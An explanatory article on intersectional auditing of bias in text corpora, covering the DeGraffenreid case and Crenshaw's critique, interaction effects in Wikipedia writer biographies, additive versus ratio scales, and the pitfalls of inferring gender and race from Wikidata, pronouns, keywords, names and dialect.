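# Intersectional auditing of bias in text corpora

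## What it means to compare groups along several axes

A corpus is a collection of texts that researchers treat as one body of data, such as every biography on English Wikipedia, a century of newspapers, or the web pages used to train a language model. Auditing a corpus means checking whether groups of people fare unequally in it. Most audits group people by one attribute, or axis, such as gender or race, but an intersectional audit uses two or more at once. For example, an auditor can treat Black women as a group of their own (an intersectional group) and compare them with Black men, white women and white men.

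### What can be unequal in a text

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 of them, or 82%, gave no working definition of bias. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023), a study of colonial Caribbean newspapers, defines bias in a text as the use of words or constructions that imply a prejudice against some group. This definition is clear but covers only wording, so a newspaper that never mentions Black women would not count as biased against them.

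It helps to distinguish between how much text a corpus has about a group, what that text says about the group's members, and how text written by those members is handled. The amount of text depends on both the number of articles or sentences and their length. Handling includes deciding which texts go into a corpus and which labels they get, such as "offensive" or "low quality", and these decisions can disadvantage some writers more than others.

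*A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) reviews 79 papers from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, and its examples cover content, amount and handling. Many studies examine content by looking at which words occur near "black" or near typically African American names. One team came across a difference in the amount of text while building a test of racial associations, when it had to drop some African American names because they hardly appeared in its corpora. The survey also cites an experiment on handling, in which annotators marked fewer tweets in African American English as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect the writer was probably using.

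These three inequalities can occur separately. A corpus might contain few articles about a group but describe its members warmly in all of them, so an auditor has to say which inequality they mean. A gap is the difference between two groups on a stated measure, and the reference group is the one the other is compared against. A gap is not by itself a harm. Ghosh and Wilson insist on distinguishing bias, which is a slant, from harm, in which someone loses an opportunity or resource (allocative harm) or is depicted unfairly (representational harm). They count erasure, the absence of a group, as a representational harm.

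### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

The case for combining axes comes from a lawsuit that five Black women brought in 1975 against General Motors and the United Automobile Workers over layoffs at the company's assembly plant in St. Louis. Under the union contract, the plant laid off its newest workers first. The women argued that this rule perpetuated past discrimination. General Motors had kept Black women out for years, so those it finally hired were the newest workers and were laid off first.

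The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's judgment in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977) gives hiring and layoff figures for the company's St. Louis plant. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut its workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, laying off workers hired after May 1968. The janitor was the only Black woman who kept her job.

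Figures for women in general could not show this. The plant had employed women before 1970, mostly in the "cushion room", where workers made seats and upholstery, and no Black woman worked there. The trial judge reasoned that because the company had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the layoff rule could not perpetuate past sex discrimination. He thus used the hiring of white women to answer a complaint by Black women. He also accepted the company's defence that Missouri law had restricted women's work.

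Figures for Black workers in general have the corresponding fault of pooling women with men. If a plant hires Black men and turns Black women away, the total still shows Black people getting jobs. The judge thought the race claim was viable but wanted to merge it with another race case against the same company. The plaintiffs objected that their claim was not purely about race.

In May 1976, Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976) that the women could sue over race, sex, or either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both". He feared a stream of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". He dismissed the sex claim on its merits and the race claim without prejudice, so the women could bring the race claim again. The decision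 was weak as law from the start, because the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld part of the result on other grounds, sent part of it back, and said that it did not "subscribe entirely" to his reasoning.

*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), by the law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw, introduced the term intersectionality. In it, she criticized what she called the single-axis framework, in which courts treat white women's experience as the model of sex discrimination and Black men's as the model of race discrimination. The law then protects a Black woman only to the extent that her experience resembles one or the other.

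Crenshaw argued that Black women experience discrimination in several ways, not all of them unique to Black women. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person may be hit by cars from one direction or from several at once. Sometimes Black women's experience resembles white women's, and sometimes it resembles Black men's. Often they face race and sex discrimination together. And sometimes they suffer discrimination "as Black women", in a way that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". These are separate possible findings for an auditor, who can distinguish them only by examining the data.

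In a second case in the article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court made the opposite mistake. It refused to let a Black woman use statistics on all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held 70 to 77% of the first-level supervisory jobs at the company, Black men 9 to 11%, white women 2 to 3%, and Black women 0 to 2%. Limited to the figures for Black women, she had too few people for a statistical case. By the court's reckoning, promoting just two Black women would have produced the expected number. Text audits run into both problems, because pooling groups can hide a gap, while the separate groups may be too small to show it.

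### The two-by-two table

The simplest intersectional audit covers two genders and two origins. We call the origins A and B, where the reference group usually comes from A.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin A** (e.g. white) | A men | A women |
| **Origin B** (e.g. Black) | B men | B women |

A single-axis comparison uses only the totals for the two columns or the two rows. The four cells allow six pairwise comparisons between groups.

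| Comparison | What differs between the groups |
|---|---|
| A women with A men | Gender, within origin A |
| B women with B men | Gender, within origin B |
| B men with A men | Origin, among men |
| B women with A women | Origin, among women |
| B women with A men | Both |
| A women with B men | Both, in opposite directions |

The first four comparisons are the easiest to interpret because they change one attribute and hold the other fixed. Comparing Black women with white men may well produce the largest gap, but an auditor cannot tell from it how much of the gap goes with gender and how much with race. To find out whether the combination matters in its own right, the auditor compares the gender gap among Black people with the gender gap among white people. The difference between these two gaps is the interaction.

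Judge Wangelin's worry about permutations had a basis in arithmetic. In *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, the sociologist Leslie McCall (2005) notes that crossing two genders with three social classes makes six groups, and adding two races makes twelve. Twelve groups give 66 pairs to compare. Groups also shrink quickly as axes are added. In the Caribbean newspapers, the software that Borenstein and colleagues used identified 601,468 people and classified 1,548 of them as non-white women, about one in 390.

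### Two readings of intersectionality

Intersectionality can be read as a claim about outcomes or about power. The first claim is that people with a particular combination of attributes fare differently from what either attribute alone would suggest, which a researcher with enough data can check. The second is that institutions, laws and habits of thought produce the categories and rank people by them, a process that no table can capture.

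Crenshaw's article supports both. The passage about the sum sounds testable. But she also describes a basement where people disadvantaged in any way stand on one another's shoulders, with those who bear every disadvantage at the bottom. The people in the room above open a hatch that admits only those who can say that "but for" one thing they would already be upstairs. Here she objects to who designed the hatch, and measuring how far down each person stands would not settle that objection.

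Research on fairness in AI has mostly taken the first reading. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) examined 30 of its papers and found that nearly all dealt with multiple social categories in some way, but only 53% touched on power. None of the five papers concerned with data before training, the work closest to a corpus audit, touched on power. They repeat an older complaint that researchers have reduced intersectionality to a "two-by-two analysis of gender by race". They do not object to comparing subgroups, but they want researchers to add the history and institutions that made the groups unequal.

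An audit table can show that an encyclopedia's biographies of Black women are short. Auditors need other methods to find out who writes the encyclopedia, who decides which lives deserve an entry, and why those people are in a position to decide. Cho, Crenshaw and McCall (2013) describe a debate over whether the people intersectionality is about have a fixed identity or one that institutions keep making and remaking. Auditors have to take a position on this before they count, because every person must go into a cell of the table. Scholars still dispute whether statistics can capture intersectional theory at all.

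McCall sorts researchers by how they treat such categories. Those who take what she calls the anticategorical approach distrust categories because they think life is too fluid to fit them and that drawing the lines helps create the inequality. Intracategorical researchers look closely at one neglected group, often through narratives or case studies, and use categories warily. Intercategorical researchers provisionally adopt existing categories to measure inequality among all the groups those categories define. Corpus audits of the kind in the table are intercategorical.

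McCall's own work on wages shows what the last approach can yield. In Dallas in 1989, the gap between women's and men's wages was smaller than the average for American cities, but among the college-educated it was larger. In Detroit the reverse was true. In both cities, the average for all women misdescribed some of them. McCall leaves open the possibility that broad groups sometimes describe the finer ones well enough. That seems the right attitude for an audit of text too, because finer groups require so much data.

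### Race through men, gender through white women

Field and colleagues report that almost all the research on text they surveyed looked at a single axis, as Crenshaw found the courts had done. They also report that studies of race tended to centre on Black men and studies of gender on white women. Of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 151 dealt with gender and only 57 with race or ethnicity.

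Part of the explanation is probably an unspoken default. Researchers isolating race tend to picture men of different races, and those isolating gender tend to picture white men and women. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) makes a related point about language generally, which treats the male perspective as universal and the female as niche.

Researchers kept comparing groups by race alone because they reused lists that sorted names only by race. Field and colleagues found 11 papers that took their lists of names from the same three earlier works. Six of the 11 used one set of African American and European American names, some of which originally came from a 1998 study in which psychology students judged how likely each name was to belong to a Black or a white American.

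Of the 78,821 women in the Caribbean newspapers, about 2% were identifiably non-white. Borenstein and colleagues counted everyone else as white because the papers seldom stated that a person was white. Anyone who compares women with men in that corpus is therefore mostly comparing white women with white men, even if unintentionally. Among the non-white people whose gender the software could classify, men outnumbered women by about three to one, so the non-white group in a comparison by race is mostly men.

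Researchers have since begun to combine the axes, but Borenstein and colleagues noted in 2023 that most such work tested language models, and that few studies had looked for intersectional bias in text that people wrote. New tools still leave out intersectional bias. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), whose pipeline looks for bias in text data, covers gender, age and religion one at a time and lists this first among its limitations.

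## How a comparison of women and men can hide or exaggerate a gap

Few audits of human writing publish a figure for each of the four groups in the two-by-two table. *WikiBio* (Stranisci, Damiano and colleagues, 2023) does so for Wikipedia's biographies of writers. Readers can use its figures to calculate what a plain comparison of women with men would have shown, and compare that result with the figures for the four groups.

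### Counting the events in writers' lives

The study covers about 48,400 writers born since 1808. The researchers sorted them by gender and origin using Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of machine-readable facts. They call writers Transnational if they were born outside the Western countries or belong to an ethnic minority, and call everyone else Western. A Black novelist from Chicago therefore counts as Transnational, because the second axis is origin, not citizenship. The sorting depends on what Wikidata's volunteers have entered. Kronk (2026) found in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* that only 1.2% of the people in the database have a stated ethnic group, so the Western groups probably include some minority writers whose entries don't state their ethnicity.

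To measure how much a biography tells about its subject's life, the researchers counted events. An event is a single word for something the subject did, underwent or was, such as "married", "award" or the word "writer" in "was a Nigerian writer". The researchers used one language model to find mentions of the subject and dropped the 22% of sentences that had none. They then used another model to mark the event words in the remaining sentences.

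The researchers tested both models against biographies they had labelled by hand. The F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.81 for mentions and about 0.86 for events. All 20 hand-labelled biographies were about African and African American writers, so the study gives no accuracy for Western writers. If a model missed more events in one group's biographies, it would distort the gaps.

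| Group | Biographies | Events per biography | Average birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 28,036 | 56.08 | 1936 |
| Western women | 12,413 | 43.73 | 1944 |
| Transnational men | 5,471 | 52.10 | 1943 |
| Transnational women | 2,470 | 50.92 | 1951 |

### Pooled gaps and the gaps inside them

Across all origins, the women's biographies average 44.9 events and the men's 55.4, a gap of about 10.5. The gap is 12.35 among Western writers but only 1.18 among Transnational writers. The pooled figure exaggerates the gap among Transnational writers about ninefold and somewhat understates the gap among Western writers.

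The pooled gap is so close to the Western gap because five out of six writers in the sample are Western. With equal numbers of Western and Transnational writers, the pooled gap would have been about 6.8, without any change to the text of the biographies. A pooled gap therefore depends partly on who is in the corpus, so two corpora can have different pooled gaps even if each group is treated the same way in both.

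Pooling women and men hides the differences between Western and Transnational biographies almost completely. On average, Transnational men have 3.98 fewer events than Western men, while Transnational women have 7.19 more than Western women. Men outnumber women by more than two to one in both origins, so the smaller gap among men nearly cancels the larger one among women. The pooled averages are 52.3 events for Western biographies and 51.7 for Transnational ones, and an auditor who saw only this difference of 0.6 would probably conclude that origin made no difference.

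Stranisci and colleagues put more weight on totals. They conclude that Wikipedia underrepresents Transnational women in both biographies and events, since under 5% of the events concern them. But Transnational women are also only 5.1% of the writers, so the shortage of events comes from a shortage of biographies. The researchers also judge that ethnicity causes more underrepresentation than gender, because 11.2% of events concern Transnational men and 21.4% concern Western women. This comparison also mostly reflects the sizes of the groups. To say whether a group has too few biographies, an auditor needs an estimate of how many writers it has produced, which the study does not provide.

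### The additive prediction

Suppose gender and origin each had a separate effect on the number of events, and the two effects simply added up. Western men have 56.08 events. Take off 12.35 for being a woman and 3.98 for being Transnational, and the additive prediction for Transnational women is 39.75. The actual figure is 50.92, and the excess of 11.17 is the interaction, as the two gender gaps confirm:

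(50.92 − 52.10) − (43.73 − 56.08) = −1.18 + 12.35 = 11.17

Calculating the interaction from the origin gaps gives the same result, 7.19 − (−3.98) = 11.17. If the interaction were zero, the gender gap would be the same for both origins.

The calculation started from Western men because researchers usually take the most privileged group as the reference. *Intersectional equity in health care*, a study of gender and education in northern Sweden, uses highly educated men as the reference. It compares the doubly disadvantaged group with them directly, then subtracts the separate gaps for gender and education. When the same method is applied to the writers, Transnational women are 5.16 events behind Western men, whereas the separate gaps together would have put them 16.33 behind.

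With Transnational men as the reference group, Western men have 3.98 more events and Transnational women have 1.18 fewer. Adding both differences to the figure for Transnational men predicts 54.90 events for Western women, who actually have 43.73. The discrepancy is still 11.17, but it now looks like a penalty for Western women instead of a bonus for Transnational women.

We can't choose between these descriptions by arithmetic alone, but the table helps somewhat. Three of the groups have between 50 and 57 events, and Western women have well below that. Taken at face value, the outlier is Wikipedia's sparse coverage of Western women writers. An auditor who always starts from white or Western men could easily miss this.

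The published averages come without any measure of how much event counts vary between individual biographies. Because the articles differ greatly in length, the spread could plausibly be about as large as the average. If so, chance could easily produce a gap of 1.18 but would be very unlikely to produce an interaction of 11.17.

### Differences and ratios

Two gaps can also be combined by multiplying instead of adding. Western women's biographies have 78% as many events as Western men's, and Transnational men's have 93% as many as Western men's. Multiplying the two percentages predicts about 41 events for Transnational women. That is close to the additive prediction of 39.75 and far below the actual 50.92, so here both methods show an interaction in the same direction.

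They need not agree. The numbers below are invented and stand for the average length of a biography in sentences.

| Corpus | A men | A women | B men | B women | B women, predicted by adding | B women, predicted by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

In corpus 1, women have 10 fewer sentences than men in both origin groups, so the differences show no interaction. The ratios do show one, because A women have three quarters as many sentences as A men, while B women have only half as many as B men. In corpus 2, the ratios are equal but the differences are not. In corpus 3, B women have 8 more sentences than the additive prediction and 2 fewer than the ratio prediction. An auditor using differences could truthfully report that B women do better than their two disadvantages would suggest,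 and an auditor using ratios could truthfully report that they do worse.

This is common. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that when both factors affect the outcome, an interaction must appear in the differences, the ratios or both. So if both attributes affect the outcome and an auditor finds no interaction in the differences, there is one in the ratios, and vice versa.

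Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, advises researchers to choose a scale before estimating. For most policy questions he reports a preference for differences, which show how much of the outcome is at stake. Differences suit article length, since the loss to readers of a short biography is the number of missing sentences. But additive predictions stop making sense when gaps are large compared with the averages. If A women and B men in corpus 2 each averaged 15 sentences, the prediction for B women would be minus 10. The safest course is to publish all four averages, as Stranisci and colleagues did, so that readers can compare the groups on either scale.

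Another, more basic mistake with ratios is to treat the worst-off group as proof of an interaction. Kronk divides each group's share of the people in Wikidata by its share of the world's population. The ratio is 0.57 for women and 0.11 for women from outside Western Europe and North America, which Kronk describes as worse than either axis separately. But a group with two disadvantages will also be worse off than a group with only one of them if the disadvantages simply multiply without interacting.

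Based on Kronk's other figures, the ratio for people from outside the region is about 0.55, since they account for 47% of the citizenship statements and 86% of the world's population. Multiplying 0.55 by 0.57 gives 0.31, so 0.11 would imply a very strong interaction. It would also mean that only about one in ten of the people from outside the region are women, a lower share than in any ethnic group Kronk lists. More likely, the calculation included the 62% of people with no recorded citizenship. Without them, the ratio would be about 0.29, leaving hardly any interaction.

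### Marriage words

A count of events does not show what kind of events they are. Earlier research found that Wikipedia biographies emphasize women's private lives, but it grouped women of all origins together. According to *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015), an English Wikipedia biography that mentioned a divorce was 4.4 times as likely to be about a woman as about a man, and the figures for five other languages ranged from 4.2 to 4.8. *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married* (Sun and Peng, 2021) found that articles tend to mix personal events into accounts of women's careers but not men's.

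Stranisci and colleagues looked for the event words that best separate Transnational women from each of the other three groups. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of word frequencies are. Let p be a word's share of all the event words in one group's biographies, q its share in the other's, and m the average of p and q. With both groups weighted equally, the divergence is

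½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where Σ means adding up over all words. It is 0 if the groups use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. As Gallagher, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Word Shift Graphs*, explain, the total splits into a contribution from each word, which allows a researcher to rank the words.

The ranking favours words whose frequencies in the two groups differ by a large ratio. Suppose a word makes up 4 in every 1,000 event words in one group and 1 in the other, while a more common word makes up 20 in the first group and 17 in the second. Both differ by 3 in 1,000, but the rarer word contributes about eight times as much. A contribution is never negative, so the researcher has to check separately which group uses the word more.

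In a comparison of Transnational women and men, the words most typical of the women include "married", "marriage" and "divorced", while the men's include "chairman", "politician" and "elected". Both lists contain family words, with "daughter" and "mother" for the women and "son" and "father" for the men, but only the women's list contains marriage words.

When Transnational women are compared with Western men, the 20 words most typical of the women include no marriage words. Many are about education and achievement, such as "degree", "award" and "schooling". The researchers single out "mother" as the one remaining sign of a possible gender bias, though "daughter" is also on the list. They conclude that gender bias is clearest when women and men of the same origin are compared, and that comparisons across origins blur it.

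The other lists suggest why. "Married" is typical of Western women compared with Transnational women, and of all Western writers compared with all Transnational writers. If Wikipedia mentions marriage more often for Western writers of both sexes, it could mention marriage much more often for Transnational women than for Transnational men, but about as often as for Western men. The difference by origin would then hide the difference by gender, much as it did in the event counts.

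This remains a guess, because the lists rank the words without giving their frequencies. A word can drop out of a top 20 without becoming less common if other words overtake it. "Married" may still be more common for Transnational women than for Western men, even though "award" and "degree" rank above it.

### Birth years and athletes

The four groups differ in age as well as gender and origin. "Death" and "died" are never distinctive words for Transnational women, but they are for groups compared with them, which the researchers attribute to age. The average Transnational woman in the sample was born in 1951 and the average Western man in 1936, so more of the women are still alive.

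Birth year is therefore a confounder for the word lists, and it could affect the event counts too, but it explains the interaction poorly. Women were born on average 8 years later than men in both origin groups, and Transnational writers 7 years later than Western ones in both genders. If each later year of birth added or removed the same number of events for everyone, both gender gaps would shift by the same amount and the interaction would stay at 11.17. Birth year could explain the interaction only if it mattered more in some groups or periods than in others.

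The sports words are more worrying because one doesn't expect them in the lives of novelists. "Defeated", "defeating", "win" and "lost" are typical of Transnational women compared with each of the other three groups. "Seeded" is typical of them compared with Transnational men and with Western women, and "match" and "injury" are typical compared with Western women. The sample probably includes tennis players or other athletes whom Wikidata also lists as writers, perhaps because they published a memoir.

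Articles about athletes often go through a career match by match, and each result adds events. About 60 such biographies with 300 extra events each would raise the average for all 2,470 Transnational women by more than 7 events, which is their entire lead over Western women. The published tables don't show whether this happened. An auditor with the data could remove the athletes and recount, or compare only writers with the same set of occupations.

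Wikipedia's editors may also hold Transnational women to a higher standard. If only the most accomplished get an article, those articles will have more to report, and a high average would be a sign of exclusion. The event counts cannot rule this out, because they cover only people who have articles.

### Women and men of one nationality

Comparing women and men of a single nationality can remove gender gaps that come from differences between countries. Hollink, van Aggelen and van Ossenbruggen (2018), in *Using the Web of Data to Study Gender Differences*, examined the Wikidata entries of 969 women and 2,693 men who were or had been members of the European Parliament. The median entry held 20 kinds of fact for both women and men, but some kinds were more typical of one gender. Identification numbers from the Finnish parliament, for example, were among the facts most typical of women. Women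 were 27 of the 50 members who had one, but 26% of all members.

The difference arises largely because Finland elects more women than Hungary does, not because of how editors treat women. In 2017, Finland had 8 women and 5 men in the European Parliament, while Hungary had 4 women and 16 men. Nationality could not create such a difference in a comparison of Finnish members alone. Hollink and colleagues found no evidence that women's entries contained more about family or relationships than men's. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, cites their study as a sign that some apparent gender bias may come from citizenship.

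"Place of death" and "child" were typical of men, and Twitter usernames were typical of women. Hollink and colleagues suggest that this is because men made up more of the parliament in earlier years, so the male members are older on average. Comparing only members from the same country would not remove this age difference if women there entered politics a generation after men.

The choice of average also affected which group came out ahead. The median woman had an article in 5 of Wikipedia's language editions and the median man in 4, but the mean was 5.9 for women and 6.4 for men. A few internationally famous men probably account for the higher mean. Stranisci and colleagues published only means for their writers, so a similar reversal could have gone unnoticed.

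Narrowing the comparison to one occupation in one country can also reverse a gap. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026) describes a census of 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of 146 American research universities in 2024. Wikipedia had biographies of 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men. Bayer and Czarking0 (2026) note in *Women in blue?* that the trend reversed only in 2022, so an audit of the same profession a few years earlier would not have found women ahead.

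The overall gap of 1.9 percentage points is smaller than the gap among either associate or full professors, partly because so many of the women were assistant professors. Women were 47% of the assistant professors but only 30% of the full professors, and senior people are more likely to have a biography. Among assistant professors, there was no significant difference between women and men. Among associate professors, 3.13% of women and 0.87% of men had a biography, and the difference was larger among full professors.

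Comparing only people of one nationality also hides differences between nationalities that an auditor may want to find. If editors write equally short articles about a country's women and men, the gender gap is zero, even if they write little about anyone from that country. Transnational writers partly fit this pattern. Their gender gap is only 1.18 events, but they make up just 16% of the sample, which a comparison confined to them would not show.

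*Demographic disparity in Wikipedia coverage* (2025) tracked more than a million biographies in the 12 largest language editions from 2010 to 2020. From 2015, women did broadly well on the number of languages they appeared in, but a gender gap in the amount of text persisted throughout the period. Some nationalities also had less coverage than others. Comparing women with men inside each country could reveal the gap in text, but finding the shortfall of a whole nationality also requires comparing countries.

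An auditor also cannot assume that a result for one nationality holds for another. The gender gap in events is ten times as large in the Western group as in the Transnational group, which combines Nigerians, Koreans and Black Americans, whose gaps may differ just as much.

### Women's share of biographies by country

The simplest measure of amount is the share of biographies about women. WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write Wikipedia articles about women, put this share at 20.38% of English Wikipedia's 2,135,812 biographies on 20 June 2026. In August 2026, Kronk found that women made up 28.71% of people with a stated gender in Wikidata, which also covers people without an English article.

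Kronk maps the share of women by country of citizenship but prints percentages only for groups such as occupations, languages and ethnic groups. Women were 36.5% of the people recorded as African American, 18.4% of Han Chinese, 14.8% of Arabs and 12.6% of Bengalis. These figures need caution because so few entries state an ethnic group. Kronk also gives the same percentages for speakers of Arabic and Bengali as for Arabs and Bengalis, which may be a copying error.

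The most recent ranking of countries is in *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (Klein and Konieczny, 2015), which used Wikidata from October 2014. The overall share of women was then only 15.6%, so the levels are out of date.

| Country | Women's share of biographies, October 2014 |
|---|---|
| Sweden | 34.5% |
| South Korea | 34.4% |
| Philippines | 32.3% |
| Bahrain | 31.7% |
| China | 28.1% |
| Australia | 27.6% |
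| Japan | 27.3% |

Sweden and South Korea have almost the same share of women in their biographies, but the World Economic Forum's index of equality between women and men ranked Sweden 4th and South Korea 117th. Klein and Konieczny suspected that celebrities were the reason, since fame in entertainment is more evenly divided between women and men than power is. To test this, they searched the opening of biographies in seven languages for words such as "singer", "actor" and "model". By this measure, women were significantly more likely than men to be celebrities. A high share of women in a country's biographies may therefore reflect women's fame in entertainment more than their equality in parliament or universities.

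The share of women also varies with birth year. TexLibris, the blog of the University of Texas Libraries, reports that women were the subjects of 23% of biographies of people born in 1963 and 29% of biographies of people born in 1983. A country whose biographies are mostly of living people therefore tends to have a higher share of women than one whose biographies reach back centuries, even if editors treat women the same way in both.

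## Assigning people and texts to groups

Before auditors can compare groups, they have to decide who belongs to each one. Corpora rarely include this information, so auditors usually infer gender and race from databases, the text itself or people's names. Some of these sources record how a writer or editor saw the person. Others give only a guess, based on what is likely for someone with a certain name or way of writing. Few record how people describe themselves.

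| Source of the label | What it captures | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata field | What a volunteer entered, sometimes from the person's own statements | Anyone whose field is empty |
| Wikipedia category | How editors classify the person | People whom no editor has put in the category |
| Pronouns | How writers refer to the person | People who go by "they" |
| Keyword list | How writers describe the person | People described in other words, or not at all |
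| First name or surname | A guess from other people with that name | Non-binary people, and people whose names are common in several groups |
| Dialect classifier | A guess from the writing | Group members who write in the standard language |

### Wikidata, categories and pronouns

Field, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, combined the first three methods to sort 444,045 English Wikipedia articles about living people. They took gender mainly from Wikidata. For 38,955 articles with no Wikidata entry and no sign of a non-binary identity, they inferred gender from the more common pronouns in the article. In articles with an entry, the pronouns matched it 98.0% of the time.

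Assigning gender by the majority of pronouns can mislead if, for example, an article about a woman says a lot about her husband. *Exploring the personal and professional factors associated with student evaluations* (2020) used a stricter rule to infer professors' gender from student reviews. It assigned a gender only if the count of one kind of pronoun was greater than the square of the other count. Ten masculine pronouns and three feminine ones were enough to label a professor male, because 10 is more than 9, but four and three were not. The rule still labeled 99.7% of the professors. Neither rule can identify someone as non-binary.

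Wikidata can record people as non-binary, but it recorded some people in Wikipedia's non-binary categories as "male" or "female". Field and colleagues therefore searched the categories too, and found 200 non-binary people, 261 transgender women and 85 transgender men. They treated everyone recorded simply as female or male as cisgender, so some transgender people are probably in the wrong group. Dividing the 200 non-binary people by race as well would leave very few in each group.

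Only 3.4% of the articles had a Wikidata entry for ethnic group, so the researchers assigned race using categories such as "American academics of Mexican descent", leaving out those for expatriates. They checked the African American group against the existing Wikidata entries. Precision, the share of labelled people who belong in the group, was 98.5%, and recall, the share of the group's members who got the label, was 69.0%.

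The researchers accepted the low recall, reasoning that leaving people out only makes a sample smaller, while including the wrong people changes which population it represents. But leaving people out is harmless only if the missing 31% resemble the rest, and they may not. Articles with more categories tend to be longer, so a group identified through categories could look better covered than it is.

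People of several origins are hard to classify with a method that allows only one label per person. Field and colleagues let their racial groups overlap, and 410 articles were in both the African American and the Hispanic/Latinx group. Counting someone in both groups complicates comparisons between the two but is harmless when an auditor compares each with white people.

### Keywords in colonial newspapers

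The people in the Caribbean newspapers have no Wikidata entries. Borenstein and colleagues used software to gather the mentions of each person in a text, such as a name, "she" and "the widow". They then labelled a person female if any mention matched a list of words like "she", "Mrs" and "wife", and non-white if any matched a list of 18 words like "negro", "mulatto" and "creole". These labels reflect how the papers' writers, mostly European colonists, saw people.

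Some of the words are ambiguous. "Brown" is also a surname, and colonists also used "creole" for white people born in the islands. One of the researchers checked 56 cases by hand and found that the software had assigned the right gender and race in about 80% of them. The label "female" was wrong 21% of the time, often because the software had labeled a ship as a woman. The published percentages suggest only 28 cases for each label, so the true error rate for "female" could plausibly be between 10% and 40%.

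### Names and dialects

Tools that infer demographics from names use reference data such as birth records or voter files. If 77% of the people called Leslie in the data are women, a tool that must assign one gender to each name will label every Leslie a woman and be wrong about the other 23%. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compares such guesses with how 19,924 social scientists described themselves in a survey.

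The most popular tool for inferring gender from names misclassified only 4.6% of people overall, but about 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. One reason is that writing Chinese names in the Latin alphabet removes information, so a man's name and a woman's name that differ in Mandarin can both become "Zhang Wei". The tool misclassified every non-binary person because it could only output male or female.

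Race was harder to infer from names, and the best tool mislabelled more than half of the Black scholars. It was right more often for those with a parent who had a PhD than for those whose parents had not gone to college, so a sample of Black authors chosen by name may also be skewed by class.

Social media posts often lack a real name, so auditors may use dialect as a proxy for race. In *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022) used a classifier to label tweets as African American English or Standard American English. They point out that not all African Americans use African American English and that some people of other races do.

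To label gender, they trained the language model BERT on tweets by people who had stated their gender, and kept only labels with a confidence above 0.8. Even so, about one label in five was wrong. Their counts may also be unreliable. For one dataset, they list 2,716 masculine tweets but 3,157 that are both masculine and in African American English, which is impossible if the second group is part of the first.

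### Who counts as white

Wikipedia editors usually leave white Americans' race unstated, so an auditor cannot collect their articles by racial category. Barack Obama's article is in the category "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush's is in "Governors of Texas", and there is no category for white governors of Texas.

Field and colleagues therefore defined the group as every article with an "American" category and no category or Wikidata entry pointing to a race other than white. After checking pictures and outside sources, they estimated that about 90% of the people in it were white. The group had 93,486 articles, so about 9,300 could be about people of other races, nearly as many as the 9,668 articles in the African American group. The researchers had already removed football and basketball players, whose articles very often had no racial category, and noticed the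 same problem with jazz musicians.

Mixing groups up in this way usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose a share *a* of the people labelled African American are really white, and a share *b* of those labelled white are really African American. If the mislabelled people are typical of the group they really belong to, then

measured gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true gap

The precision above gives an *a* of 0.015, and *b* is 0.10 if we assume that everyone wrongly placed in the leftover group is African American. The auditor would then measure 88.5% of the true gap. That is tolerable, but the tweet classifier's error rates would shrink a measured gender gap to 58% of its real size.

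People whom a classifier mislabels are often atypical of their group. A woman labelled as a man probably writes more like a man than most women do. An auditor who uses these labels therefore compares people who write in a typically feminine way with people who write in a typically masculine way, and any difference in how others treat their tweets may come from writing style rather than gender.

### Small error rates in small groups

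Errors do the most damage when a group is much smaller than the one it gets confused with, as intersectional groups often are. The Caribbean newspapers, for example, have only 1,548 people labelled as non-white women, compared with about 77,000 labelled as white women. Mislabelling 1% of the white women as non-white would wrongly add about 770 people to the smaller group, making up a third of it, but would hardly change the white group. Mislabelling 1% of the men as women would add about 3,900 people to a group of 78,821, or less than 5% of the new total.

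The main problem in this corpus is probably that non-white women were labelled white. In the hand check, 18% of the "white" labels were wrong, compared with about 4% of the "non-white" labels. If 2% of the women labelled white were actually non-white, the study would have missed half of the non-white women.

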